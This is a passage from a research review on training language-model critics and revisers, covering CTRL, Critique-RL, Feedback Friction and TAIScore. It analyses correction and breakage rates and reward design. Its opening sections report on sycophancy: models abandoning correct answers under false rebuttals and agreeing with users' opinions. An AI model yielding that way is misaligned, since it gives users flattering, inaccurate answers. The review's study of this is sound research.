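| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training reduced yielding in two families and raised it by 3.3 points in the third, though researchers often blame it for sycophancy because people tend to rate agreement highly. OLMo's yielding rose by another 4.1 points in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Apparently, rewarding a model for correct first answers doesn't necessarily teach it to defend them.

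The base models yielded most, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Base models without a chat format received a prompt that ended in "Revised Answer:", which implies that the answer should change. Supervised fine-tuning also did not always reduce yielding. It raised SmolLM3's rate from 24.5%, measured after an intermediate stage of training on reasoning, to 53.4%.

Agreement with a user's opinions, by contrast, rose from about 72% in the base models to between 92% and 94% in the final ones. Yang, Zehr and colleagues also searched the training data for material that might encourage sycophancy, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from supervised fine-tuning. They scored the data with a pattern of internal activity that they had found using opinion questions, so the scores may do little to explain why a model gives up a correct sum.

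### Good feedback that models do not use

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite failure, in which a model does not correct a wrong answer. When a model answered a problem incorrectly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the attempt. It was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, the full solution, and a filter removed the final answer from its feedback. The model could then try again, up to ten times. Because only wrong answers went back for revision, the experiment could not detect whether feedback led the model to change right answers to wrong ones.

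The models improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, even the best stayed 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the sound feedback. On GPQA, the science test that Jin and colleagues also used, the gap was 3% to 8%. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

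Specific feedback still helped far more than a bare "The answer is wrong!" Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than with the bare statement. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options even after the feedback had ruled them out.

A model can have a low correction rate and a high breakage rate at once, so the finding that models kept wrong answers is compatible with the other experiments, where they readily gave up right ones. The two groups of experiments also used different answers. Those that remain wrong after several rounds are the ones a model is least able or least likely to change.

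Jiang and colleagues attributed most of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still made after feedback to the model's resistance to the feedback, rather than to flaws in the feedback. They found no sign that overconfidence or familiarity with the subject explained the resistance. Making the model's output more random and rejecting answers it had already tried helped only partly.

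Some of these failures may come from inability rather than resistance. In one task, the models multiplied five-digit numbers by the rules of base-16 arithmetic, and none exceeded 20% accuracy after ten rounds. A model may accept advice about such a problem and still be unable to carry it out. As in the sorting task, a critic trained on reward would then earn no reward for accurate advice.

### What planted challenges leave out

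Suppose a critic falsely complains about a share h of the right answers, and the reviser gives up a share b of the answers it complains about. If the reviser leaves the other right answers alone, the breakage rate is

h · b

Experiments that challenge every right answer set h to 1 and measure b. In the sorting experiment, the supervised critic's advice led GPT-3 to break at least 39% of the correctly sorted lists. If false complaints caused all of this damage, GPT-3 gave in to at least 39% of them, and to more if the critic complained about only some of the correct lists. GPT-4 Turbo gave in to a bare claim of error 30.6% of the time, which is too low a rate to cause this much damage even if the critic complained about every correct list.

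A value of b measured in one of these experiments may not hold for a real critic. Researchers usually challenge right answers regardless of how doubtful they look. A trained critic is more likely to complain about answers that look wrong, and the reviser may also be less confident in those. In that case, planted challenges would understate the damage per complaint. They could also overstate it, because GPT-5.5's false rebuttals were meant to be plausible, whereas a critic trained by imitation may produce a stock complaint that a capable reviser can easily check and dismiss. The critiques that Gemini damaged in the video study have the same limitation, since Gemini invented their errors on request.

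Natural critiques can also mix true and false points, so a reviser that accepts the whole critique may fix one passage and spoil another. A test that plants one false claim in an otherwise correct answer cannot show this. Self-refinement prompts also normally tell the reviser to use the critique, while "Are you sure?" leaves the model free to keep its answer.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares planted faults with more natural ones, though only in responses that really had a problem. Models tried to improve 2,000 responses with planted faults and 1,000 from naturalistic data. Without feedback, the larger model resolved 86.3% of the planted problems but only about 70% of the natural ones. Feedback raised these figures to 95.6% and 89%, so it helped the larger model about half as much on planted problems as on natural ones. The smaller model gained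 more from feedback on planted problems (35 points) than on natural ones (27 points).

None of these experiments measured how often a model adopted wrong comments in a working tool, such as a code-review assistant. Measuring this would require knowing which comments were false, whether the model acted on them, and whether the code had worked before the change.

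## Training a code critic on whether the revised program works

Programs are convenient for studying critiques because unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known outputs, can show whether it worked before and after a revision. In a system called CTRL, Xie and colleagues trained a critic first by imitation and then by reward, and counted how many programs the reviser fixed and broke after each stage. The critic and the reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model with 32 billion parameters, and only the critic was trained. The reviser broke about 38% of the working programs when the critic had been trained only by imitation, and about 11% after reward training.

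The comparison is cleaner than the one in the sorting experiment because the example critiques were about the reviser's own errors, not planted ones.

### Example critiques written with test results

The training problems came from TACO, a collection of tasks from programming competitions, which Xie and colleagues cut from 26,443 problems to 18,820. For each problem, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote a program, a sandbox ran it against the tests, and the model then wrote a critique with a hint about the result:

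- If the program passed every test, the hint said so and recommended brief, positive feedback.
- If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start.
- If it passed some tests, the hint gave a failing input with the expected and actual outputs.
- If it crashed, the hint gave the faulty code and the error message.

The researchers instructed the model not to mention the hint and discarded critiques that did. They then trained the critic to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and the program, without the hint.

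On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, critiques written with test results raised the share of solved problems from 7.88% to 11.76% and broke no working program. Giving the reviser the raw test results without a critique raised the share only to 8.97%. The harm after imitation training is therefore unlikely to come from bad example critiques.

A more likely cause, which Xie and colleagues did not test, is that the examples relied on information the critic didn't have. The hint might have given the exact input on which a program fails, so the example critique could name it. A critic without the hint has to find such an input by reading the code, but imitation trains it to make a similarly confident claim even if it has found nothing. The advice to start afresh is especially risky because a reviser that follows it discards the whole program.

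### How GRPO scores a group of critiques

In the reward stage, a critique scored 1 if the revised program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, which Akyürek and colleagues had used for sorting, but training was unstable. A critique's value depends on its whole text, because a bad suggestion near the end can undo a correct diagnosis at the start. PPO's second network estimates that value at each point in the text, and its estimates were too noisy to be useful. Each critique in the sorting work was a single stock sentence, which may be why PPO had worked there.

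Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, the reviser acts on each one separately, and training compares each score R with the others in the group. The advantage of a critique is

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

One sample problem in the study is to check whether every odd index in a list holds an odd number. According to the printed critique, the first program also required even numbers at even indices. That program would wrongly reject the list 1, 3, because Python counts from 0, so the 1 is at an even index. Suppose the critic writes the four critiques below, invented for illustration.

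| Critique | Score of the revised program | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The program should not check even indices | 1 | +1.73 |
| The program should use a simple loop | 0 | −0.58 |
| The program fails on an empty list | 0 | −0.58 |
| The program is correct | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first critique gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update therefore favours only the first critique. If all four revisions had passed or all four had failed, the advantages would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the group.

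Now suppose the first program was correct, three critiques left it alone, and one made a false complaint that led the reviser to break it. The false complaint gets −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each. The penalty for a harmful critique is larger when such critiques are rarer in the group. In the groups of eight that Xie and colleagues used, a single harmful critique gets −2.65.

The score does not depend on the critic's verdict. A critique that calls a working program incorrect but suggests only harmless changes gets the same score as one that suggests no changes.

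The critic also trained on far more critiques in the reward stage than in the imitation stage, which had one per problem. Reward training used eight critiques of each of four programs per problem, over two passes through the data, or about 1.2 million critiques if no problem dropped out. Xie and colleagues did not extend imitation training to match this, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

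### Corrections and breakages on CodeContests

The correction and breakage figures must be shares of all problems, because they add up only that way. The paper's description of its results suggests instead that they are shares of the wrong and the right programs, respectively. For the supervised critic, 7.88 + 3.52 − 3.03 = 8.37, which matches the reported 8.36% apart from rounding. For the reward-trained critic, 7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

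| Source of critiques | Solved after revision | Wrong made right, share of all | Right made wrong, share of all | Right programs broken | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% | 23% | 10% |
| Supervised critic | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% | 38% | 9% |
| Reward-trained critic | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11% | 32% |
| Untrained critic with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% | 0% | |

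These breakage rates are based on very few programs. The CodeContests test set has 165 problems (*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, 2022), so the reviser wrote about 13 working programs per run, or 65 over the five runs that Xie and colleagues averaged. The reviser broke 25 of them with the supervised critic and 7 with the reward-trained one. Many of the 65 probably solve the same problems in different runs. If the reviser had solved the same 13 problems every time, the critics would differ by three or four problems.

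Reward training increased the number of solved programs by 28 over the five runs. Nearly two thirds of that gain, 18 programs, came from revisions breaking fewer working programs, and the other 10 came from revisions fixing more faulty ones.

The supervised critic did not lower overall accuracy, but only because so few of the reviser's initial programs were correct. Initial accuracy was 7.88%, just below the 9% above which revising with this critic would break more programs than it fixed. If programs were fixed and broken at the same rates when initial accuracy was 30.5%, as it was for Qwen2.5-Coder on an easier test called LiveCodeBench, accuracy would fall to about 21%. The rates would probably differ on easier problems, and Xie and colleagues reported no results for the supervised critic on any other test or with any other reviser.

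They also had no direct-revision baseline. The nearest substitute, the untrained critic, gained only half a point. Without the baseline, we can't tell how much of the 11.76% the reviser would achieve on a second try with no critique. The comparison between the two trained critics still holds, since the reviser got one new try with each.

### A better judge that did more damage

Xie and colleagues reported that imitation substantially improved the critic's judgment, but the reviser broke more working programs afterwards. They measured judgment by averaging the critic's F1 scores for passing and failing programs. The score for failing programs, for example, is high only if the critic finds most of the failing programs and most of those it calls incorrect really fail. The average rose from 61.2 for the untrained critic to 68.6 after imitation and 69.1 after reward training.

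The labels of the two scores appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, the supervised critic scores 95.5 on programs that passed and 41.3 on programs that failed. Those scores are possible only if at least 89% of the programs passed, but only about 8% of the reviser's first programs did. With the labels swapped, the scores and the 7.88% pass rate determine how often each critic called a program incorrect. The table shows these rates, assuming that Xie and colleagues measured the critics' judgment on the same first programs.

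| Critic | Wrong programs called incorrect | Right programs called incorrect | Right programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81% | 34% | 23% |
| Supervised | 96% | 63% | 38% |
| Reward-trained | 90% | 37% | 11% |

If this reconstruction is correct, imitation made the critic much more likely to call any program incorrect. That raises its average accuracy on a test where 92% of programs are wrong. A critic that called every program incorrect would have been right 92% of the time, about as often as the supervised critic. But the supervised critic also called nearly twice as many working programs incorrect as the untrained critic did, and working programs are the only ones a revision can break.

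Reward training helped in two ways. The critic called 37% of working programs incorrect, down from 63%, though this is still slightly above the untrained critic's share. The reviser also broke fewer of the working programs that the critic had called incorrect, about 29% instead of 61%, assuming it broke no other working programs. The advice that came with a false verdict therefore became less harmful, as one would expect from a reward that ignores the verdict. False verdicts are still a problem for anyone who uses the critic to check code.

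Xie and colleagues also tested the reward-trained critic on JudgeBench, where it had to pick the better of two GPT-4o answers. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, which the critic had not been trained on.

### Several rounds of revision

Training covered only one round of critique and revision, but the critic kept helping over further rounds. The share of CodeContests problems solved rose from 7.88% initially to 14.18% after two rounds, 15.15% after three and 16.24% after five. The share of problems where a correct first program ended up wrong stayed between 0.85% and 0.97%. After five rounds, the reviser had solved 9.21% of problems with the untrained critic and 12.48% with GPT-4o as the critic. With either of these critics, 2.42% of problems went from correct to wrong.

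Progress slowed sooner than the formula for repeated revision predicts. If the correction and breakage rates stayed as they were in the first round, the formula gives 15.0%, 17.8% and 22.0% after two, three and five rounds. Breakages hardly grew, so they did not cause the shortfall. The programs still wrong after the first round were presumably harder to repair, and the loop also stops revising any wrong program that the critic accepts.

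Five rounds of revision can produce six programs per problem, while the initial 7.88% is based on one program. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that when models get an equal number of tries, the gains from repairing their own programs are often modest and sometimes absent. Xie and colleagues did not compare CTRL with six independent attempts. That comparison would also need a way to choose among the six, and the critic's verdicts might provide one.

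### Other tests and a stronger reviser

Xie and colleagues trained the critic only with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, but they also tested it with GPT-4o. Besides CodeContests, they used LiveCodeBench, another collection of competition problems, and MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises. The table shows the share of problems solved after one revision.

| Reviser and test | First try | Untrained Qwen critic | GPT-4o as critic | Reward-trained critic |
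|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CodeContests | 7.88% | 8.36% | 10.67% | 11.76% |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.14% | 32.32% | 33.21% |
| Qwen, MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.83% | 77.46% | 78.84% |
| GPT-4o, CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 20.97% | 23.03% |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 34.82% | 33.39% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.41% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests the critic transferred well to GPT-4o, raising its result by 2.4 points in one round and by 4.8 points in five, to 25.45%. GPT-4o gained nothing overall from five rounds of its own critiques. With the critic's advice, it broke 12% of its working programs, close to Qwen's 11%. Xie and colleagues present the transfer as evidence for scalable oversight, since a weaker model helped a stronger one.

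The LiveCodeBench results do not support that conclusion. GPT-4o gained 3.0 points with the untrained critic and 1.1 with the reward-trained one, and after five rounds it still scored 1.4 points higher with the untrained critic. Reward training may have tailored the critic's advice to Qwen. The difference is also small. The reported percentages all fit a test of 112 problems run five times, so the critics differed by about two problems per run.

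On MBPP+, where more than three quarters of the first programs already worked, the reward-trained critic raised accuracy by only 1.0 and 0.2 points with the two revisers. The other two critics did not raise it with either reviser. When Qwen revised five times using GPT-4o's critiques, it corrected 4.3% of all programs but broke 7.6%, so its accuracy fell to 74.60%.

Programs revised on the reward-trained critic's advice were also more likely to run out of time. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs Qwen revised this way timed out, compared with 10.54% of its first programs and 8.93% of those it revised on GPT-4o's advice. Xie and colleagues attribute this to more comprehensive solutions. The critic's advice also led to larger rewrites. On a scale where 1 means identical code, the revised programs' average similarity to the originals was 0.31, compared with 0.48 for self-critique.

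A published critique suggests another explanation for the timeouts, which is that the critic recommends slow methods. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted each kind in a single pass and added the totals, so it counted substrings that met both conditions twice. The critique correctly mentions this overlap but wrongly claims that the program also ignores some substrings. It advises checking every substring with nested loops, which would give the right count but take far longer on a long string. A reward for passing tests favours slow, simple methods as long as they finish in time, and it doesn't penalise the critique's false claim.

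### Later work on code

Later researchers have mostly changed the design rather than repeated the comparison. *ReVeal* (2025) trains a single model to write, verify and revise programs, and reports higher scores than CTRL with almost no breakages. However, its model can run code while it works, whereas CTRL's critic only reads code. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a critic and a program-writing model together. The program-writing model uses the critic's signal only when the critic's predictions agree with the results of running the programs, so a critic that misjudges working code has less influence on training.

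Test results don't protect against false premises if a model wrote the tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes a program that passed the public and hidden tests but failed a test that a model had generated from an unreliable reference solution. Two existing self-correction methods gave misleading signals of this kind about working programs on many problems, and one of them left accuracy below its initial level.

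*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that critics trained by imitation can help. The study trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to imitate the advice that Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model, gave to coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands over many steps. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and received advice every five or ten steps. The 4-billion-parameter critic raised the success rate of all six agents, by 2.6 to 13.6 points. It also did better with every agent than the same model without this training, so the gains didn't come only from receiving advice.

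Another model judged a sample of the supervised critic's critiques and found that 18% recommended the wrong next steps and 53% pointed in the right direction but were too vague. Training the critic further with DPO, on pairs of better and worse critiques that Claude had chosen, added another 0.6 to 5.0 points. Like CriticGPT's reward, this training signal was based on the quality of the critique and not on what the agent achieved with it.

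Several differences from CTRL could explain why imitation did no net harm. The critic commented on unfinished work, which the agent could still test. The agents solved at most 21.6% of the issues on their own, so they had few successes to lose. Claude also saw only what the trained critic would later see, which was the record of the agent's steps without the hidden test results.

One experiment supports the idea that critics should not imitate what they can't work out for themselves. An agent solved 40.6% of the issues when Claude's advice could include exact commands and code, compared with 26.8% when Claude gave only general guidance. With advice from the 8-billion-parameter critic, the same agent solved 12.6% when the critic had learned to imitate the detailed advice and 13.8% when it had learned to imitate the general kind. That difference is only six issues out of 500, but detail clearly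 did not improve the small critic's advice as it had improved Claude's.

### Web pages

In *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended reward training to interactive web pages. One model, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters in the main experiments, writes a page, critiques it from the source code alone and revises it, and training improves all three roles together. A browser clicks through each page and checks whether it meets the requirements. The study includes a trained version of direct revision but no supervised critic, so it cannot repeat CTRL's main comparison.

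Its reward also covers the verdict, which CTRL's ignored. The critic has to say whether each requirement is met, and its judgment score is

share of failures recognised + share of successes recognised − 1

A critic that marks every program as wrong scores 0 on this measure. On the reconstructed CTRL figures, the untrained critic scores 0.47, the supervised critic 0.33 and the reward-trained critic 0.53. The supervised critic ranks last by this measure, but not by the F1 average.

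For the first 15 updates, Meng and colleagues rewarded only this judgment score. After that, they rewarded the average improvement over three revisions, plus a fifth of the judgment score. The table shows results on two sets of tasks, WebRise and WebGen-Bench, both scored out of 100.

| Training | WebRise, first page | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, first page | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
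| Direct revision, no critic | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| Critic rewarded for judgment only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Critic rewarded for improvement only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both rewards from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Judgment first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

Meng and colleagues conclude that learned critiques add value beyond a second try. The final scores support this, but most of the advantage was already present in the first pages, before any revision. On WebGen-Bench, the full method started 11.6 points ahead of direct revision and finished 12.2 points ahead. On WebRise, its revisions added 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 for direct revision. This smaller gain doesn't show that its critiques were worse, because a better first page leaves less to repair. Learning to critique seems to have made the model better at writing pages, which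 matters in practice but is a different benefit from better advice. When Meng and colleagues paired critics and page writers from different points in training, the same writer did make better revisions with later critics.

The closest parallel to CTRL is a comparison in which only the critic was trained, using the method from *Critique-RL*, while the reviser was kept fixed. The trained critic scored 1.0 point higher than an untrained one on WebRise (33.8 against 32.8) but 2.6 points lower on WebGen-Bench (28.5 against 31.1). Training only the critic on reward therefore did not reliably help here.

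Individual cases show why the improvement score is a noisy measure of a critique's quality. Two critiques of one page gave the same verdicts, but only the one that located the fault disabling a signing button led to a repair. In another case, two critiques correctly recommended adding the same missing code, but one of the revisions still left it out. CTRL scored each critique by a single revision, so one such omission could give a good critique a low score. Averaging over three revisions reduces this problem.

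The instructions in this loop also make false complaints riskier. They tell the critic to "assume every requirement is broken until the code proves otherwise" and the reviser to delete and rewrite every feature the critic flags. In one published case, the critic wrongly reported that selecting messages in a chat did not work, and blamed a hidden checkbox. The reviser updated the checkbox but kept the code that controlled the selection, and the feature still worked. Meng and colleagues did not report how often false complaints caused harm.

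## When rewarding better revisions trains a poor critic

Training a critic on the results of its critiques can still produce a bad critic. When Meng and colleagues trained only the critic that reviewed their web pages, results improved on one set of tasks and got worse on the other. Part of the problem is the choice of score. Scores that all appear to reward good revisions can lead critics to complain much more or much less, and some give a critic credit for improvements the reviser would have made anyway.

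### Three ways to score a revision

*Critique-RL* compared three scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The critic and the reviser were both Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the reviser to follow critiques faithfully and then kept it fixed. They trained the critic by imitation and then by reward. Let R(y) be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define R(y′) the same way for the revised answer.

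- The final-result score is R(y′).
- The gain score is R(y′) − R(y), which is 1 for a repair, −1 for a breakage and 0 otherwise.
- The correction score is 1 for a repair, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 whenever the revised answer is wrong.

The final-result and gain scores made the critic timid, so the reviser broke fewer right answers but did not correct many more wrong ones. The correction score made the critic aggressive, so the reviser corrected more wrong answers but kept breaking right ones. Under each score, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. These results appear only as training curves, so the exact sizes of the effects are unknown.

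The accounting from the rule for speaking up explains the aggressive critic. If an answer has probability q of being right, a no-change critique earns an expected correction score of 0.2·q. A complaint earns 0.2·q·k + (1 − q)·f. Complaining therefore pays when

q < f / (f + 0.2·(1 − k))

With k = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.79, but a cut-off of 0.43 would maximise accuracy. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, complaining about it lowers the chance of a right final answer from 70% to 51% but raises the expected score from 0.14 to 0.17.

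Whether this bias matters depends on the training algorithm. *Critique-RL* used RLOO, which compares each critique's score with the average of the others in its group. With RLOO, making a right answer wrong lowers a critique's advantage by only a fifth as much as fixing a wrong answer raises it. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the critiques in a group are about the same first answer, only two scores are possible, and the division makes the gap between them the same size whether that answer was right or wrong. With GRPO as Xie and colleagues used it, each critique would therefore get the same advantage under all three scores.

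The final-result and gain scores are not biased in this way. For a given first answer, they differ only by the constant R(y). Adding a constant to every critique's score doesn't change the expected gradient, because the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. Any difference between the two scores' results must therefore come from chance or details of the training.

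Both scores also reward the critic for using the right cut-off, so it probably complains too rarely because of how it learns. In the main experiments, the 3-billion-parameter reviser got 66% of GSM8K problems right at the first attempt. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones would have to treat each as 66% likely to be right, and with the values of k and f above, it would score best by never complaining. Once it rarely complains, the critiques in most groups lead to identical results, and the critic can learn little about which complaints work. *Critique-RL* instead argues that scores based on the reviser's answers don't account for the critic's judgment. Either explanation is a reason to train that judgment directly.

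### Training judgment first

*Critique-RL* splits reward training into two stages. In the first, a critique earns 1 if its verdict on the first answer is correct and 0 if not, so the reviser isn't needed to score it. In the second, the critic maximises

R(y′) + β₁·V − β₂·KL

where V is 1 for a correct verdict and KL is the critic's divergence from the first-stage model. The main text gives β₁ as 0.2, but an appendix gives 0.9.

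Rewarding the verdict as well as the revision shifts the cut-off for complaining to (f + β₁) / (f + 1 − k + 2β₁). With k = 0.6 and f = 0.3, the cut-off is 0.45 for the smaller value of β₁ and 0.48 for the larger. The critic will therefore still complain slightly too often, but it learns something from every critique, including those that don't affect the reviser's answer.

The researchers used the 3-billion-parameter models to test which parts of the method mattered. MATH is a set of competition problems, and AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

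| Reward training | MATH, right after revision | MATH, correct verdicts | AQuA, right after revision | AQuA, correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both, no verdict reward or KL penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Both, with the gain score in the second | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
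| Both, with the correction score in the second | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The gain score has the same expected gradient as the final-result score, so comparing their results helps estimate the size of chance effects. Accuracy on AQuA was 2.8 points lower with the gain score, or seven questions on a test of 254, the size that fits the reported percentages. The other changes to the method reduced the number of correct answers by five to eight, so the AQuA results are not enough to tell which parts matter.

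The MATH results are more informative because the percentages fit a test of 5,000 questions. The first stage raised the critic's judging accuracy 12 points above the supervised critic's, but raised the accuracy of revised answers by only 1.7 points (from 44.2% to 45.9%). Better judgment helps less on MATH because 63% of the first answers were wrong, so a critic that flags too many answers as wrong does little damage. Skipping the first stage lowered the score by only one point, so the order of training may matter less than having a verdict reward at all.

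A test of different settings on GSM8K also suggests that the published scores are partly due to luck. Changing β₁ from 0.9 to 0.88 or 0.92 lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 74.6% or 74.7%. Similarly small changes to two other settings also lowered it, and all six alternatives scored between 74.2% and 74.7%. Changes this small are unlikely to matter in themselves, so the researchers probably chose the settings that happened to score highest. A typical run might reach about 74.5%.

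### A mixed record for imitation

The main results compare critics trained in five ways. The table below covers all of them except STaR, which repeats imitation training on the critic's own successful critiques. The supervised critic learned only from critiques by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct that led to a correct revision. Two baselines were then rewarded for the revision alone, one with PPO (Retroformer) and one with GRPO (the method of Xie and colleagues). The critic and the reviser were always the same size.

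| Size and critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA | Correct verdicts on MATH, GSM8K and AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, none (first answers) | 36.9% | 66.0% | 50.0% | |
| 3B, supervised | 44.2% | 69.1% | 46.5% | 66.5%, 76.3%, 62.0% |
| 3B, revision reward with PPO | 44.5% | 70.5% | 51.2% | 65.1%, 77.6%, 58.4% |
| 3B, revision reward with GRPO | 46.1% | 70.6% | 53.5% | 69.3%, 76.7%, 62.2% |
| 3B, Critique-RL | 48.6% | 75.9% | 56.7% | 82.8%, 87.4%, 69.9% |
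| 7B, none (first answers) | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | |
| 7B, supervised | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 67.6%, 79.4%, 68.7% |
| 7B, revision reward with PPO | 52.3% | 80.8% | 63.4% | 68.0%, 77.1%, 70.6% |
| 7B, revision reward with GRPO | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 71.4%, 83.4%, 71.7% |
| 7B, Critique-RL | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 85.2%, 90.4%, 78.1% |

The supervised critics helped on MATH and GSM8K but hurt on AQuA, where the two models got 9 and 10 fewer questions right. A drop of that size could be chance if the reviser changed many answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but chance is less likely because both models did worse.

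Initial accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the supervised critics helped on GSM8K, where the first answers were more accurate than on AQuA. The critics' ability to judge answers may explain part of it. On AQuA, the 7-billion-parameter supervised critic judged 68.7% of the answers correctly, while a critic that approved every answer would have judged 63.4% correctly.

Both critics rewarded only for the revision avoided a net loss on every test. On AQuA, the 7-billion-parameter critic from *Critique-RL* beat the one trained with GRPO by only two questions, but the two-stage *Critique-RL* method led by 2.5 to 6.4 points on GSM8K and MATH. Rewarding only the revision may therefore be enough to prevent harm on these tasks, although it misses much of the possible gain.

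The supervised results only cover critiques written by a small model, so they may not apply to a critic that imitates careful human critiques. *Critique-RL* also doesn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gains may come from the second try alone. The closest comparison is with SCoRe, which trains a single model to correct its own answers and reached 56.5% on MATH, compared with 58.4% for *Critique-RL*. But SCoRe trains the reviser, while *Critique-RL* keeps it fixed, so the comparison doesn't show how well the fixed reviser would do without a critique.

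One of the additional tests suggests that much of the improvement after a critique can come from the second try itself. The reviser was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested on TheoremQA, a set of questions on mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Its first answers were right 21.6% of the time. With the supervised critic, its accuracy rose to 29.8%, even though only 24.4% of the critic's verdicts were correct. A critic that approved every answer would have been right 21.6% of the time, so the supervised critic probably approved nearly all of them, including most of the wrong ones. The two-stage method raised the critic's accuracy to 51.1%, but the reviser's to only 30.4%.

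Comparing critics with a baseline that revises without a critique can also make them look better. *ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to decide whether a post with an image and text is sarcastic. On the MMSD2.0 test, the model's first answers had an F1 score of 81.1 for sarcastic posts. Revising without a critique lowered the score to 75.9, while revising with a supervised critic gave 81.5 and with a reward-trained critic 83.1. However, the reviser had trained with feedback from the reward-trained critic, which gives that critic an advantage over the supervised one.

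Xu and colleagues rewarded the critic's verdict and the gain score in a single stage. Removing the verdict reward lowered F1 from 83.1 to 82.2, and removing the gain score instead lowered it to 82.6. On Reddit posts, which the training data did not include, revision with the reward-trained critic lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7. The model found more sarcastic posts but also mislabelled more sincere ones.

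### Gains that the critique did not cause

Tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so a judge, usually another language model, scores the results. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that the judge should not consider only whether the revision is better. A capable reviser may improve a text while ignoring the critique, and an outcome reward would then credit the critique for an improvement it didn't cause. A sound critique can also go unrewarded because the reviser can't act on it.

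The alternative reward, TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score), comes from a judge that reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision. The judge rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser acts on it, whether that aspect of the text improves, and whether the critique and revision still fit the task. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10. Training uses only this final score.

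Kim and colleagues compared critics on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks. The reviser was Qwen3-8B, whose first drafts scored 72.33. Every row below starts from these drafts and differs only in the feedback.

| Feedback | Change in score after revision |
|---|---|
| None, just a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every text | +1.01 |
| A TAIScore critic's critiques, shuffled among the texts | +0.55 |
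| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for the outcome | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAIScore | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain with the TAIScore critic would have occurred without any critique. The shuffled critiques had the same style and length as the matched ones but were about other texts. Revising with them produced a smaller gain than revising with no critique, so critiques don't help merely by sounding detailed.

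These controls show that the content of the critiques matters, but not that an outcome reward gives credit to the wrong critiques. In GRPO, all the critiques in a group concern the same first text and the same reviser. If the reviser would have improved that text anyway, every critique in the group gets the same bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. The rewards are still noisy, because a revision may turn out well or badly for reasons unrelated to the critique. TAIScore may reduce this noise, which would be reason enough to use it.

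The two rewards also used different scales. The outcome judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, for worse, equal or better. If all four critiques in a group led to better texts, they all scored 1 and the critic learned nothing from them. A judge using a scale of 1 to 10 can still rank them. Kim and colleagues did not test an outcome reward with an equally fine scale, so the advantage of 0.67 points may come partly from the scale. They also appear to have trained only one critic per reward, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

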